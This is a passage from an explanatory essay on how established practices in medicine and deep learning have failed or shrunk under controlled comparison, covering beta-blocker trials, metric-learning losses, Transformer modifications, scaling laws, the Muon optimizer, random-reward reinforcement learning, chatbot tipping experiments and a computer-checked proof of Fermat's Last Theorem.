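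Researchers then pooled individual patient data from these and other recent trials and grouped the patients by how well their hearts pumped. *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) covers patients whose hearts were somewhat weakened, and *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) covers those whose hearts pumped normally. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it.

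| Ejection fraction | Died, or had a heart attack or heart failure, on a beta-blocker | The same without one | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49% | 106 of 991 (10.7%) | 129 of 894 (14.4%) | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |
| 50% or more | 717 of 8,831 (8.1%) | 748 of 8,970 (8.3%) | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |

Patients with normal hearts got little or nothing from the drugs, and slightly more of them died with a beta-blocker (335) than without one (326). Patients with mildly weakened hearts still seem to benefit. The difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks in the table. If the drugs had the same relative effect in both, chance would produce a gap this wide about seven times in a hundred. But the European Society of Cardiology (2025) calls beta-blockers a foundational treatment for patients with even lower ejection fractions, so the benefit could plausibly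 be gradually smaller in patients with stronger hearts.

This split doesn't explain why the two trials disagreed, because similar shares of their patients had mildly weakened hearts, about 12% in REBOOT and about 15% in BETAMI–DANBLOCK. BETAMI–DANBLOCK counted more kinds of events, such as strokes, which may explain part of the disagreement, and chance may explain the rest.

Trials have also tested whether patients who have taken the drugs for years can stop. In a South Korean trial, *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026), patients who stopped after at least a year did no worse than those who continued, within the margin the researchers had set. An earlier French trial, *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024), which also counted strokes and all cardiovascular hospital admissions, did not show this.

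Neither "reversal" nor "reaffirmation" describes the history of beta-blockers well, although someone counting reversals would score REBOOT as the first and BETAMI–DANBLOCK as the second. Beta-blockers probably did save many lives in the 1980s, and the doctors who prescribed them then had good reason to believe they worked. A practice can pass a fair test and later lose its benefit because other care has improved.

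### Why nobody knows the true failure rate

Researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts, so these percentages don't measure the share of all accepted practices that would fail a test. Nobody will run a placebo trial of insulin in children with severe diabetes, for example. Editors of leading journals also like surprising results, and a common treatment's failure is more surprising than its success. Both habits would make accepted practices look worse than they are.

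The size of this distortion depends on a single number:

$$\text{observed odds of failure} = k \times \text{true odds of failure}$$

Here k is how many times more likely a failing practice is than a working one to end up in a published test. Prasad's 40% corresponds to odds of failure of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing these by k gives the odds for all established practices. If k is 2, the odds are 0.33, so 25% would fail. If k is 4, 14% would fail.

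But k could also be below 1. A reviewer of Herrera-Perez and colleagues' paper thought that publication bias works against reversals. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might end sales of their product. Industry alone paid for 9% of the trials that produced reversals, although it funded 35% to 49% of trials registered from 2006 to 2014. Other practices go untested because they seem obviously right. Bloodletting would have been missing from any count of this kind when leaving a pneumonia patient unbled looked like neglect. If k were one half, 57% of established practices would fail.

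Nobody has measured k, so the true rate could be well below or well above the published rates. The counts show only that when researchers have tested an established practice and published the result in a leading journal, the practice has failed between one time in eight and two times in five, depending on how strictly one defines failure. That is often enough that wide acceptance alone should not settle whether a treatment works.

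### Steam engines and leeches

The historical examples that LeCun and Rahimi cited have a much worse selection problem than the medical counts. People remember LeCun's telescope, steam engine and airplane because they worked. His list leaves out the flapping machines that never left the ground and the perpetual motion machines on which capable inventors wasted years, though those inventors also lacked a correct theory. A list of only successes can't show how often inventions made without a correct theory succeed.

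Examples like leeches and alchemy overstate how often accepted practices fail, because people choose them for having failed. Doctors who bled their patients also gave them cinchona bark for malaria. The bark works because it contains quinine, which nobody knew when Europeans adopted it in the seventeenth century. Inoculation protected people against smallpox long before anyone knew what a virus was. Histories of medical disasters leave out such successes, and so do most people who cite medicine as a warning to AI researchers.

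To get an unbiased sample, a researcher would have to define a population before looking at the results, such as every treatment recommended in Osler's 1892 textbook, rather than add more examples to either list. The researcher would then draw treatments at random from that population, note which ones had a theory behind them at the time, and find out how each did in a fair comparison. With 100 treatments and a failure rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is precise enough for this debate.

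Treatments that nobody ever tested properly, such as bleeding for pneumonia, would be the hardest to handle. The researcher would have to run the trials or report these cases as unknown, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem. Howick's team sampled at random, but only from treatments that Cochrane reviewers had chosen to examine, and they suspect that dramatically effective treatments are underrepresented there. Such a study is much easier in deep learning, where researchers can collect dozens of published network modifications and test them all on the same system.

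### Ideas at software companies

Large software companies provide something closer to an unbiased sample, because they can routinely run A/B tests, like OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update, and record the failures. These tests typically compare a measure such as purchases or return visits between two versions of a product. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft for years, reported with colleagues in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. About another third made no clear difference, and the rest made it worse. In heavily tuned products, such as the search engine Bing, only 10 to 20% of ideas succeeded.

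Somebody had thought each of these ideas was worth building. But they were new ideas rather than accepted practices, so they should be compared with new medical treatments, and 77% of Prasad's articles on new treatments reported success. Software engineers are probably not that much worse than doctors at guessing what will work. New treatments reach a large trial only after laboratory work and smaller trials have eliminated most candidates, and failed trials are less likely to appear in leading journals. Microsoft's figure includes failures that nobody would have bothered to write up. It also relies on surrogate outcomes, which can mislead. For example, a change that raises this week's purchases may annoy customers in the long run.

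A low success rate makes each apparent success less trustworthy. Suppose that one idea in ten really works, that a test detects 80% of those, and that a useless idea looks like an improvement 2.5% of the time. (This is the usual 5% false-positive rate, since half of the flukes look like harm.) The share of apparent improvements that are false is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.025}{0.9 \times 0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.22$$

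If a third of the ideas work, as at Microsoft overall, only about 6% of the apparent improvements are false. The AI agents that tuned networks kept about 3% of the changes they tried for Karpathy and about 15% for Red Hat. If only 3% of changes really help, half of the apparent improvements would be false even with a test this strict. An agent that keeps every change that scores better after one short run is using a much weaker test.

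## Deep-learning methods that failed or shrank under controlled comparison

Researchers who tune networks by hand can also keep useless changes that scored well by luck, and then publish them as new methods.

### How a useless change wins

Suppose a researcher has invented a component that does nothing. She trains the baseline once. Then she trains the new version 20 times, changing only the seed, and reports the best run. All 21 scores come from the same bell curve, and its standard deviation σ is the seed noise. On average, the best of n runs lies above the middle of the curve by

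$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x, so Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other runs score below x. For 20 runs the integral is 1.87. The single baseline run scores in the middle on average, so the useless component wins by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations of seed noise. The best of 5 runs would win by 1.2, and the best of 100 by 2.5. She also wins 20 times in 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best.

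Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, measured this noise by training a language model with 1.2 billion weights from three different seeds. Its average score on twelve benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Picking the best of 20 runs would therefore add about 0.4 points, nearly as much as several of the modifications they tested appeared to gain.

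The researcher could easily check whether her winner was just lucky by training it again with new seeds. If it won only by luck, its whole advantage should disappear.

In practice the 20 runs usually also differ in settings such as the learning rate. Better settings produce real gains, but the baseline might have gained as much from 20 attempts. In 2018 Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko discussed such cases in *Winner's Curse?*, named after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize. In one case, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom had tuned a type of language model from the 1990s as carefully as its newer rivals, and it beat them. The same year, Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that papers credit new architectures with gains that come from tuning.

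Reusing one test set also rewards luck. If many teams try methods on the same questions and publish whatever scores best, part of the winning margin is luck with those questions. A model that answers a share p of m questions correctly has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Near 50%, that is 2.2 points for a test of 500 questions and 9 points for a test of 30.

This worry turned out to be exaggerated for ImageNet, long the best-known image benchmark. In 2019 Recht, who helped write the alchemy speech, and three colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. The old test has 50,000 images, so luck with particular images has little effect on a model's score.

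### Training one layer at a time

From 2006 until about 2011, many researchers believed that ordinary training of a deep network would fail unless they first trained its layers one at a time. In the method that Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced in 2006, the first layer learns to represent the data without labels. The researcher then freezes it and trains the second layer on its output, and so on upwards. Only then does ordinary training adjust all the layers together. Researchers had good evidence for this practice, because deep networks that started from random weights usually did worse.

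Training without the layer-by-layer stage then improved, as researchers found better ways to set the random starting weights and adopted a simpler unit, the rectifier, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In 2011, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio compared networks with and without the stage. On a set of photographs of toys, a network with older units had an error rate of 19.3% without the stage and 17.7% with it. A network with rectifiers had an error rate of 16.4% without it and 16.5% with it. On handwritten digits, the stage still helped the rectifier network a little, lowering its error rate from 1.43% to 1.20%.

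Layer-by-layer training was useful but worse than an alternative that arrived a few years later, much like beta-blockers for patients whose hearts now survive in better shape. Its users were wrong only in thinking it was necessary. Developers of large models now train all the layers together from random weights. They still use the word "pretraining", but for the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

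### Thirteen years of progress in matching images

In metric learning, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same bird species or car model end up close together. The classic training target, the contrastive loss of 2006, is

$$L = [\,d_p - m_{\text{pos}}\,]_+ + [\,m_{\text{neg}} - d_n\,]_+$$

Here d_p is the distance between two matching images, and d_n is the distance between two non-matching images. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so the loss pulls matching images together until they are closer than m_pos and pushes non-matching images apart until they are further apart than m_neg.

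By 2019 researchers had published many replacements for this loss, and many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over it. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that much of the progress came from something other than the new losses. One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network found a bird of the right species for 48.7% of test images, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. In most papers, researchers had no separate validation data and chose settings using the test set. A poor 2016 implementation of the old losses also used only a small fraction of the available pairs in each batch, and most later researchers copied its low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

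Musgrave and his colleagues tested 14 methods with the same network and images. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of automatic search on separate validation data, then trained it ten times with the best settings.

| Images for which the closest match was correct | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
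| Online products | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

The margins of error are mostly below half a point, so the relative gains of about 4 to 5% on cars and products are real. Musgrave and colleagues call the trend since 2006 relatively flat, which is a little harsh. But the best scores on cars and products came from two loss functions invented for face recognition, which metric-learning papers had consistently left out of their comparisons.

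Most of these new losses work, but they are at best slightly better than what they were meant to replace. The shared settings put at least one loss, FastAP, at a disadvantage. It did poorly with batches of 32 images but about as well as the rest with 256.

The papers had also offered theories of why their loss functions were better. Musgrave and his colleagues point out that if a method has no advantage, any explanation of the advantage must be wrong too.

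### Changes to the Transformer

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer, including the gated component that Shazeer credited to divine benevolence. Most of the others brought no meaningful improvement, although nearly all their inventors had reported one between 2017 and 2020. To check whether they had implemented the changes badly, Sharan Narang and his colleagues at Google wrote to the inventors of 12 of them, and the six who answered all confirmed that the code was right.

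Narang's team used the same settings for every change, so inventors could object that their changes needed different ones. The team tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations it tried did better than the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the standard Transformer's. This one case can't show that tuning wouldn't have helped the other changes that did worse.

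The changes that did help were mostly small, made the model larger or slower, or were invented in the same codebase that the team used. The success of this last group suggests that a result can depend on details of the code that nobody thinks to report. Still, one change from that group, which sends each word through only a few of the network's many specialized parts, has since become common in very large models.

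Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer changes. Their baseline already included two components that had done well in 2021, a gated component and a simplified normalization step, because both are now standard. They made 19 changes to this baseline, one at a time, with the same data and settings.

With 19 useless changes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

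$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

The standard correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Six changes looked better than the baseline before the correction, but only Softpick and HybridNorm still did after it. Five others were clearly harmful even after the correction, and the remaining twelve had no effect distinguishable from chance.

The correction was probably still too lenient, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the seed noise. Allowing for that, there is about an 11% chance that one run of a useless change would differ from the baseline average by as much as HybridNorm did. Softpick has better support, because it ran with three seeds and its worst run beat the best baseline run.

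In a model with 3 billion weights, training with HybridNorm then collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 for each of three seeds. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but Zhao's team deliberately kept the settings fixed. The comparison therefore shows only which methods work at those settings.

The larger model's results are also the best evidence against the paper's pessimistic title. Seven of the more promising changes completed training at that size, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 points on the smaller model. The comparisons share a single baseline run, so an unlucky seed there would inflate every gain. But given the noise measured earlier, only an extremely unlucky seed could explain gains this large. Some of the changes that looked useless may have had effects too small to detect at 1.2 billion weights.

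### How large to make a language model

For about two years, developers built language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They were following a rule from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about

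$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. If the best N grows as C to the power a, the best D must therefore grow as C to the power 1 − a. Kaplan and his colleagues put a at about 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and put it at about 0.5.

| With 100 times as much computing | Kaplan, 2020 | Hoffmann, 2022 |
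|---|---|---|
| Exponent for weights | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Exponent for text | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Make the model larger by | 29 times | 10 times |
| Use more text by | 3.5 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly one per weight. Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, but had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also took much less compute to run.

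The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and split text into tokens slightly differently. But these differences are unlikely to explain why a model a quarter of the size did better on so many tasks, and researchers had predicted the result from experiments with smaller models.

Researchers disagree about why the first rule was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to measurements taken early in training, before the models had converged. Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the last layer's computation, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for small models, and not retuned the optimizer for each model size. After correcting these problems, Porian's team got Hoffmann's exponent. The last two causes are unequal treatment of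 small and large models, the same kind of mistake that makes a new optimizer look better than an old one.

The 2020 rule was useful but worse than an alternative. Kaplan's more basic finding, that error falls along a smooth curve as models grow, has held up. Developers don't follow the 2022 rule closely today either. It gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects many users also has to pay to run the model, so many developers train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per weight.

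### An optimizer that survived its critics

The optimizer Muon is the best example here of a contested method that held up. AdamW sets the step for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as one matrix. It keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which one can always write as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of the push along each. Muon drops Σ and moves the weights along UVᵀ, so a direction with a weak push gets as large a step as one with a strong push. Computing U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

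Muon's supporters reported that it trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. In a comparison by Wen and colleagues, it was only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon did no better than AdamW on practical tasks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their curves and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

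Wen's team also traced why one rival optimizer, Sophia, had seemed twice as fast as AdamW. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion weights. The inventors of another optimizer, SOAP, had tuned AdamW separately and claimed only a 1.4-fold speedup, the claim closest to what Wen's team measured.

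Supporters of Muon replied that Wen's team had not scaled its settings correctly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, extended μP, the theory-based recipe for learning rates, to Muon and related optimizers. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but its advantage quickly vanished as models grew if the rules were wrong.

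Small tuning errors matter so much because error falls very slowly with computing. If the loss is proportional to C to the power −α, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Qiu and colleagues cite values of α as low as 0.05. At that value, settings that make the loss 2% worse have about the same effect as a 40% difference in computing, which is the whole advantage in dispute.

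Tests on larger models have since contradicted Wen's prediction. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues compared the optimizers at NVIDIA on models with 8 to 72 billion weights and trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, especially with very large batches. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to Wen's paper, again found an advantage of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. But a modified version was 20 to 30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion weights, though the experimenters picked the settings for both by hand in that test.

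Whether Muon beats AdamW also depends on whether they are given equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave both optimizers 23 candidate settings and ran the chosen ones with five matched seeds on four small tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon was still better on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language, because Muon's extra arithmetic took up more than half of the training time. That share should be much smaller on large models with better code. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the researchers could try only one of the 23 settings.

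Muon's advantage may not last after fine-tuning, the further training that developers usually give a language model for particular uses. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once a model has trained on enough text, the AdamW version is better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per weight. If this holds for the largest models, Muon does worse than AdamW on the outcome developers care about, even though it improves the surrogate.

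For now Muon counts as useful, though its advantage is well below the factor of two its supporters first claimed. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW and its relatives remain the most common choice, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights.

### Random rewards as a sham operation

In early 2025, developers widely adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Scores rose sharply, and most people assumed that the models were learning to reason from the correct answers.

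A few months later, in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of a sham operation by replacing the checking program with a random number generator. Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. On this model and benchmark, then, nearly three-quarters of the improvement required no information about which answers were right.

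Random rewards barely improved models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and made some worse. But many researchers had been testing new training methods mainly on Qwen models, where almost any method would have looked good.

Qwen often solves problems by writing computer code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from about 65% to more than 90%, and that they tend to be right more often. Shao and colleagues think that a detail of the training rule strengthens habits the model already has. For each word, the rule maximizes

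$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

Here r is the word's new probability divided by its old one, and Â is the answer's reward minus the average for that problem. With random rewards, Â is zero on average, so the upward and downward pushes on a word's probability should cancel. But the clip stops an upward push once r reaches 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.85 never reaches its limit, because the limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. The model's common habits therefore have more room to grow than its rare ones.

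*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to memory, arguing that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On newly made problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. Its experiments suggest that the clip is too weak to teach the model anything and mainly makes its answers less varied. In those experiments, random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family.

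*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the gains to particular layers of the model that seem to retrieve memorized answers. This is weaker evidence for the memory explanation than it appears, because the study classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had really learned.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also pointed out in 2025 that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, had reported baseline scores for the untrained models that were too low. The same Qwen model scored about 64% on MATH-500 in another evaluation that used a standard prompt. Against that baseline, random rewards would have added about 7 points and correct ones about 14. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since a better prompt might also have helped the trained models.

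*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the cause as unresolved. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. Training with correct rewards is useful and still a standard way to train reasoning models, but on Qwen much of its apparent benefit had a different cause than its users believed. Researchers testing a new version of the method now have good reason to include a random-reward control, a second model family and problems newer than the model.

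### Threatening and tipping a chatbot

Many people believe that a chatbot answers better if they offer it money or threaten it. The idea of tipping spread in December 2023, after a programmer reported that GPT-4 wrote answers up to 11% longer when promised $200. Length is a poor measure of quality, and the test used only a few answers per condition. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models in general tend to do better when threatened.

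In the summer of 2025, Meincke, Mollick, Mollick and Shapiro at the Wharton School tested whether threats and tips improve a model's answers. They gave five models difficult multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, 25 times each, with and without additions to the prompt. They promised the model a thousand dollars or a trillion, and threatened to shut it down or kick a puppy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with a few exceptions in both directions. In one, a prompt written as an email distracted some models from the question.

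On single questions, accuracy sometimes rose or fell by roughly 35 percentage points, and the Wharton team took this as a sign that such prompts may be worth trying on a particular problem. Luck is a simpler explanation for much of it. If a model gets a question right half of the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.14$$

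or 14 points. The largest of 200 such differences would be about 39 points even if the prompt did nothing. The questions that seem to respond to a threat are the best-of-20 run again, and a user can check by asking another 25 times.

The Wharton team recommends simple, clear instructions. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones could respond differently, but nobody has shown in a comparison of this quality that threats improve their performance.

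### How long the errors lasted

Measured from when a belief spread to the first strong evidence against it, errors in deep learning have been short-lived.

| Belief | Began | Strong evidence against it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding helps in pneumonia | Antiquity | 1849 | About 2,000 |
| Syphilis always gets worse without mercury | About 1500 | About 1820 | 320 |
| Babies should sleep on their fronts | 1943 | By 1991 | 48 |
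| Tying the mammary arteries relieves angina | 1939 | 1959 | 20 |
| Suppressing extra heartbeats with flecainide saves lives | 1985 | 1989 | 4 |
| Deep networks need layer-by-layer training | 2006 | 2011 | 5 |
| New losses far outperform the contrastive loss | 2016 | 2020 | 4 |
| Extra computing should go mostly into larger models | 2020 | 2022 | 2 |
| New optimizers train twice as fast as AdamW | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |
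| Tips improve a chatbot's answers | 2023 | 2025 | Under 2 |

The dates are approximate, and the comparison favours deep learning more than it should. The field has been large only since about 2012, so it has not had time to produce an error that lasted fifty years. The table also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered yet, so it underestimates how long deep learning's errors last.

A fairer comparison would take all the practices that researchers adopted in one year, such as 2015, and count how many, ten years later, had failed a good test, passed one or never had one. Nobody seems to have done this for either field.

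Medicine also corrected its errors much sooner once doctors ran trials. The error about flecainide lasted four years, about as long as the one in metric learning. But the heart trial took nearly two years to reach its interim result, while Zhao's team could train a model of 1.2 billion weights in about 16 hours. Deep learning's speed advantage shrinks as models grow. Few organizations could have trained the 400 models that corrected the 2020 scaling rule, and even fewer can train a leading model twice to test one component.

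Fast tests also help only if somebody runs them. Any metric-learning group could have rerun the contrastive loss with sensible settings in days. Instead, researchers copied its low scores for four years, which made their own new methods look better.

Refuted beliefs can also persist in both fields. Textbooks from 2026 still give the original explanation of batch normalization, eight years after Santurkar's team tested it. In medicine, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis examined articles that cited early studies crediting vitamin E with preventing heart disease. Half of the articles from 2005 still favoured vitamin E, five years after a large trial had found no benefit.

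## The argument from these practices to deep learning, step by step

Rahimi compared deep learning with leeches in a speech and left most of the reasoning to his audience. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Practitioners saw bloodletting, mercury and similar practices succeed again and again.
2. They would have seen nearly the same successes if the practices had done nothing.
3. People adopt deep-learning methods because of the same kind of success signal.
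4. They have no explanatory theory that would correct the mistake.
5. So the record of success of deep-learning methods gives little reason to trust them.

We can accept the first step, since most of Rush's patients were alive when he visited them and chancres did heal under mercury. The argument depends mostly on the second step. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that a practice works by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that success if the practice works divided by the chance of seeing it if the practice is useless. The ratio was only 1.1 for the colleague's report that moved a doctor from 40% to 43%. For a researcher who compares the best of 20 runs with a single baseline run, it can't be higher than 1.05. But if she uses a test that detects 80% of real improvements and mistakes only 2.5% of useless changes for improvements, the ratio is 32.

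All three numbers describe the evidence for a particular claim. The ratio is close to 1 for some claims about networks and enormous for others, so "deep-learning methods" is too broad a subject for the argument.

### Effects too large to be mistaken

A success can be convincing without any control group if the effect is big enough. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds without any movement, followed by one period in which it moved. Counting the two hours as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of

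$$\frac{1/1}{0.5/720}=1440$$

By the same method, the ratio is 80 for a birthmark that has not changed for ten years and then fades within three months of laser treatment. It is about 20 for a heartburn operation after which the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%.

Glasziou and his colleagues suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if chance would produce the difference less than one time in a hundred. They admit that any cutoff is a matter of judgment, but simulations suggest that hidden differences between patients can rarely explain ratios beyond 5 to 10. The non-randomized studies that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene found ratios of only around 2.

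Most of the comparisons in the history of bloodletting and mercury show ratios well below 10. Bled pneumonia patients died 1.55 times as often as others in Brabin's pooled figures, and British soldiers treated without mercury had secondary symptoms 2.7 times as often. The exception is Hamilton's report from the Peninsular War, in which bled soldiers died almost 12 times as often as the others. That ratio passes the test, but Hamilton probably made the report up. Hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain a ratio that large, but a false report can.

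Many complete AI systems pass this test too. On ImageNet, a network must choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Good networks are right more than three-quarters of the time, over 750 times as often, and they stayed far above chance on the new images that Recht and his colleagues collected. A lucky seed or a weak baseline can't explain results that far above chance. LeCun's examples of the telescope and the airplane also pass the test.

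A single component seldom has an effect nearly that large. Shazeer's gated component raised the average language score by less than 2%. Adding batch normalization alone let an image classifier reach its old accuracy in a little under half the original number of steps. In another run the classifier needed only one-fourteenth as many steps, but Ioffe and Szegedy had also raised the learning rate and changed several other things, so batch normalization can't be credited with the whole speedup.

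Glasziou and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine. They write that the heartburn operation obviously works, but that finding out whether it works better than drugs requires randomized trials. Most choices in deep learning involve comparisons of this kind, because the alternative to a new optimizer is another optimizer that also works.

### Outputs that others can check

Developers also have evidence that Rush could not have had. They can repeat a training run with one thing changed, and Simon and colleagues point out that developers can record every weight and error during the run. In their view, no part of the training process is hidden, and networks are hard to understand because they are complex.

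Developers often skip such comparisons, but for some tasks people can check the network's output directly, by a method that doesn't depend on what produced it.

The clearest case is a mathematical proof. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote out a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The work took eleven days and used 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

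People have often been wrong about proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first year after a German prize was announced in 1908, contestants produced 621 incorrect proofs. Wiles presented his first version in 1993, and several mathematicians checked it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. A mathematician's confidence is therefore fairly weak evidence that a proof is correct. Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so agents that had only learned to write convincing mathematics would have failed.

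A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead if it uses an extra assumption, leaves a step unproved or proves a slightly different statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Lean's main library. A useless system would be very unlikely to pass all these checks, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

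According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to do. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do. The result is strong evidence about the AI system because software checked the proof, and success did not depend on anyone's impression of it. But most things people ask of AI, such as legal advice or hiring decisions, have no such checker.

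### A working system and its working parts

Lean verified the proof, but it did not test the way Anthropic organized the agents. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements still need proofs, and the next attempt succeeded. Martin (2026) says in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the move solved the problem.

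In November a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me, using an ordinary shared database and no guidance from a researcher. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. This team, at least, didn't need the platform. But its agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, so the platform may well have been essential in August. Too much changed between the runs to tell. Crediting the platform because it was the last thing tried before the first success would repeat a habit that Hong found among patients in southwest China.

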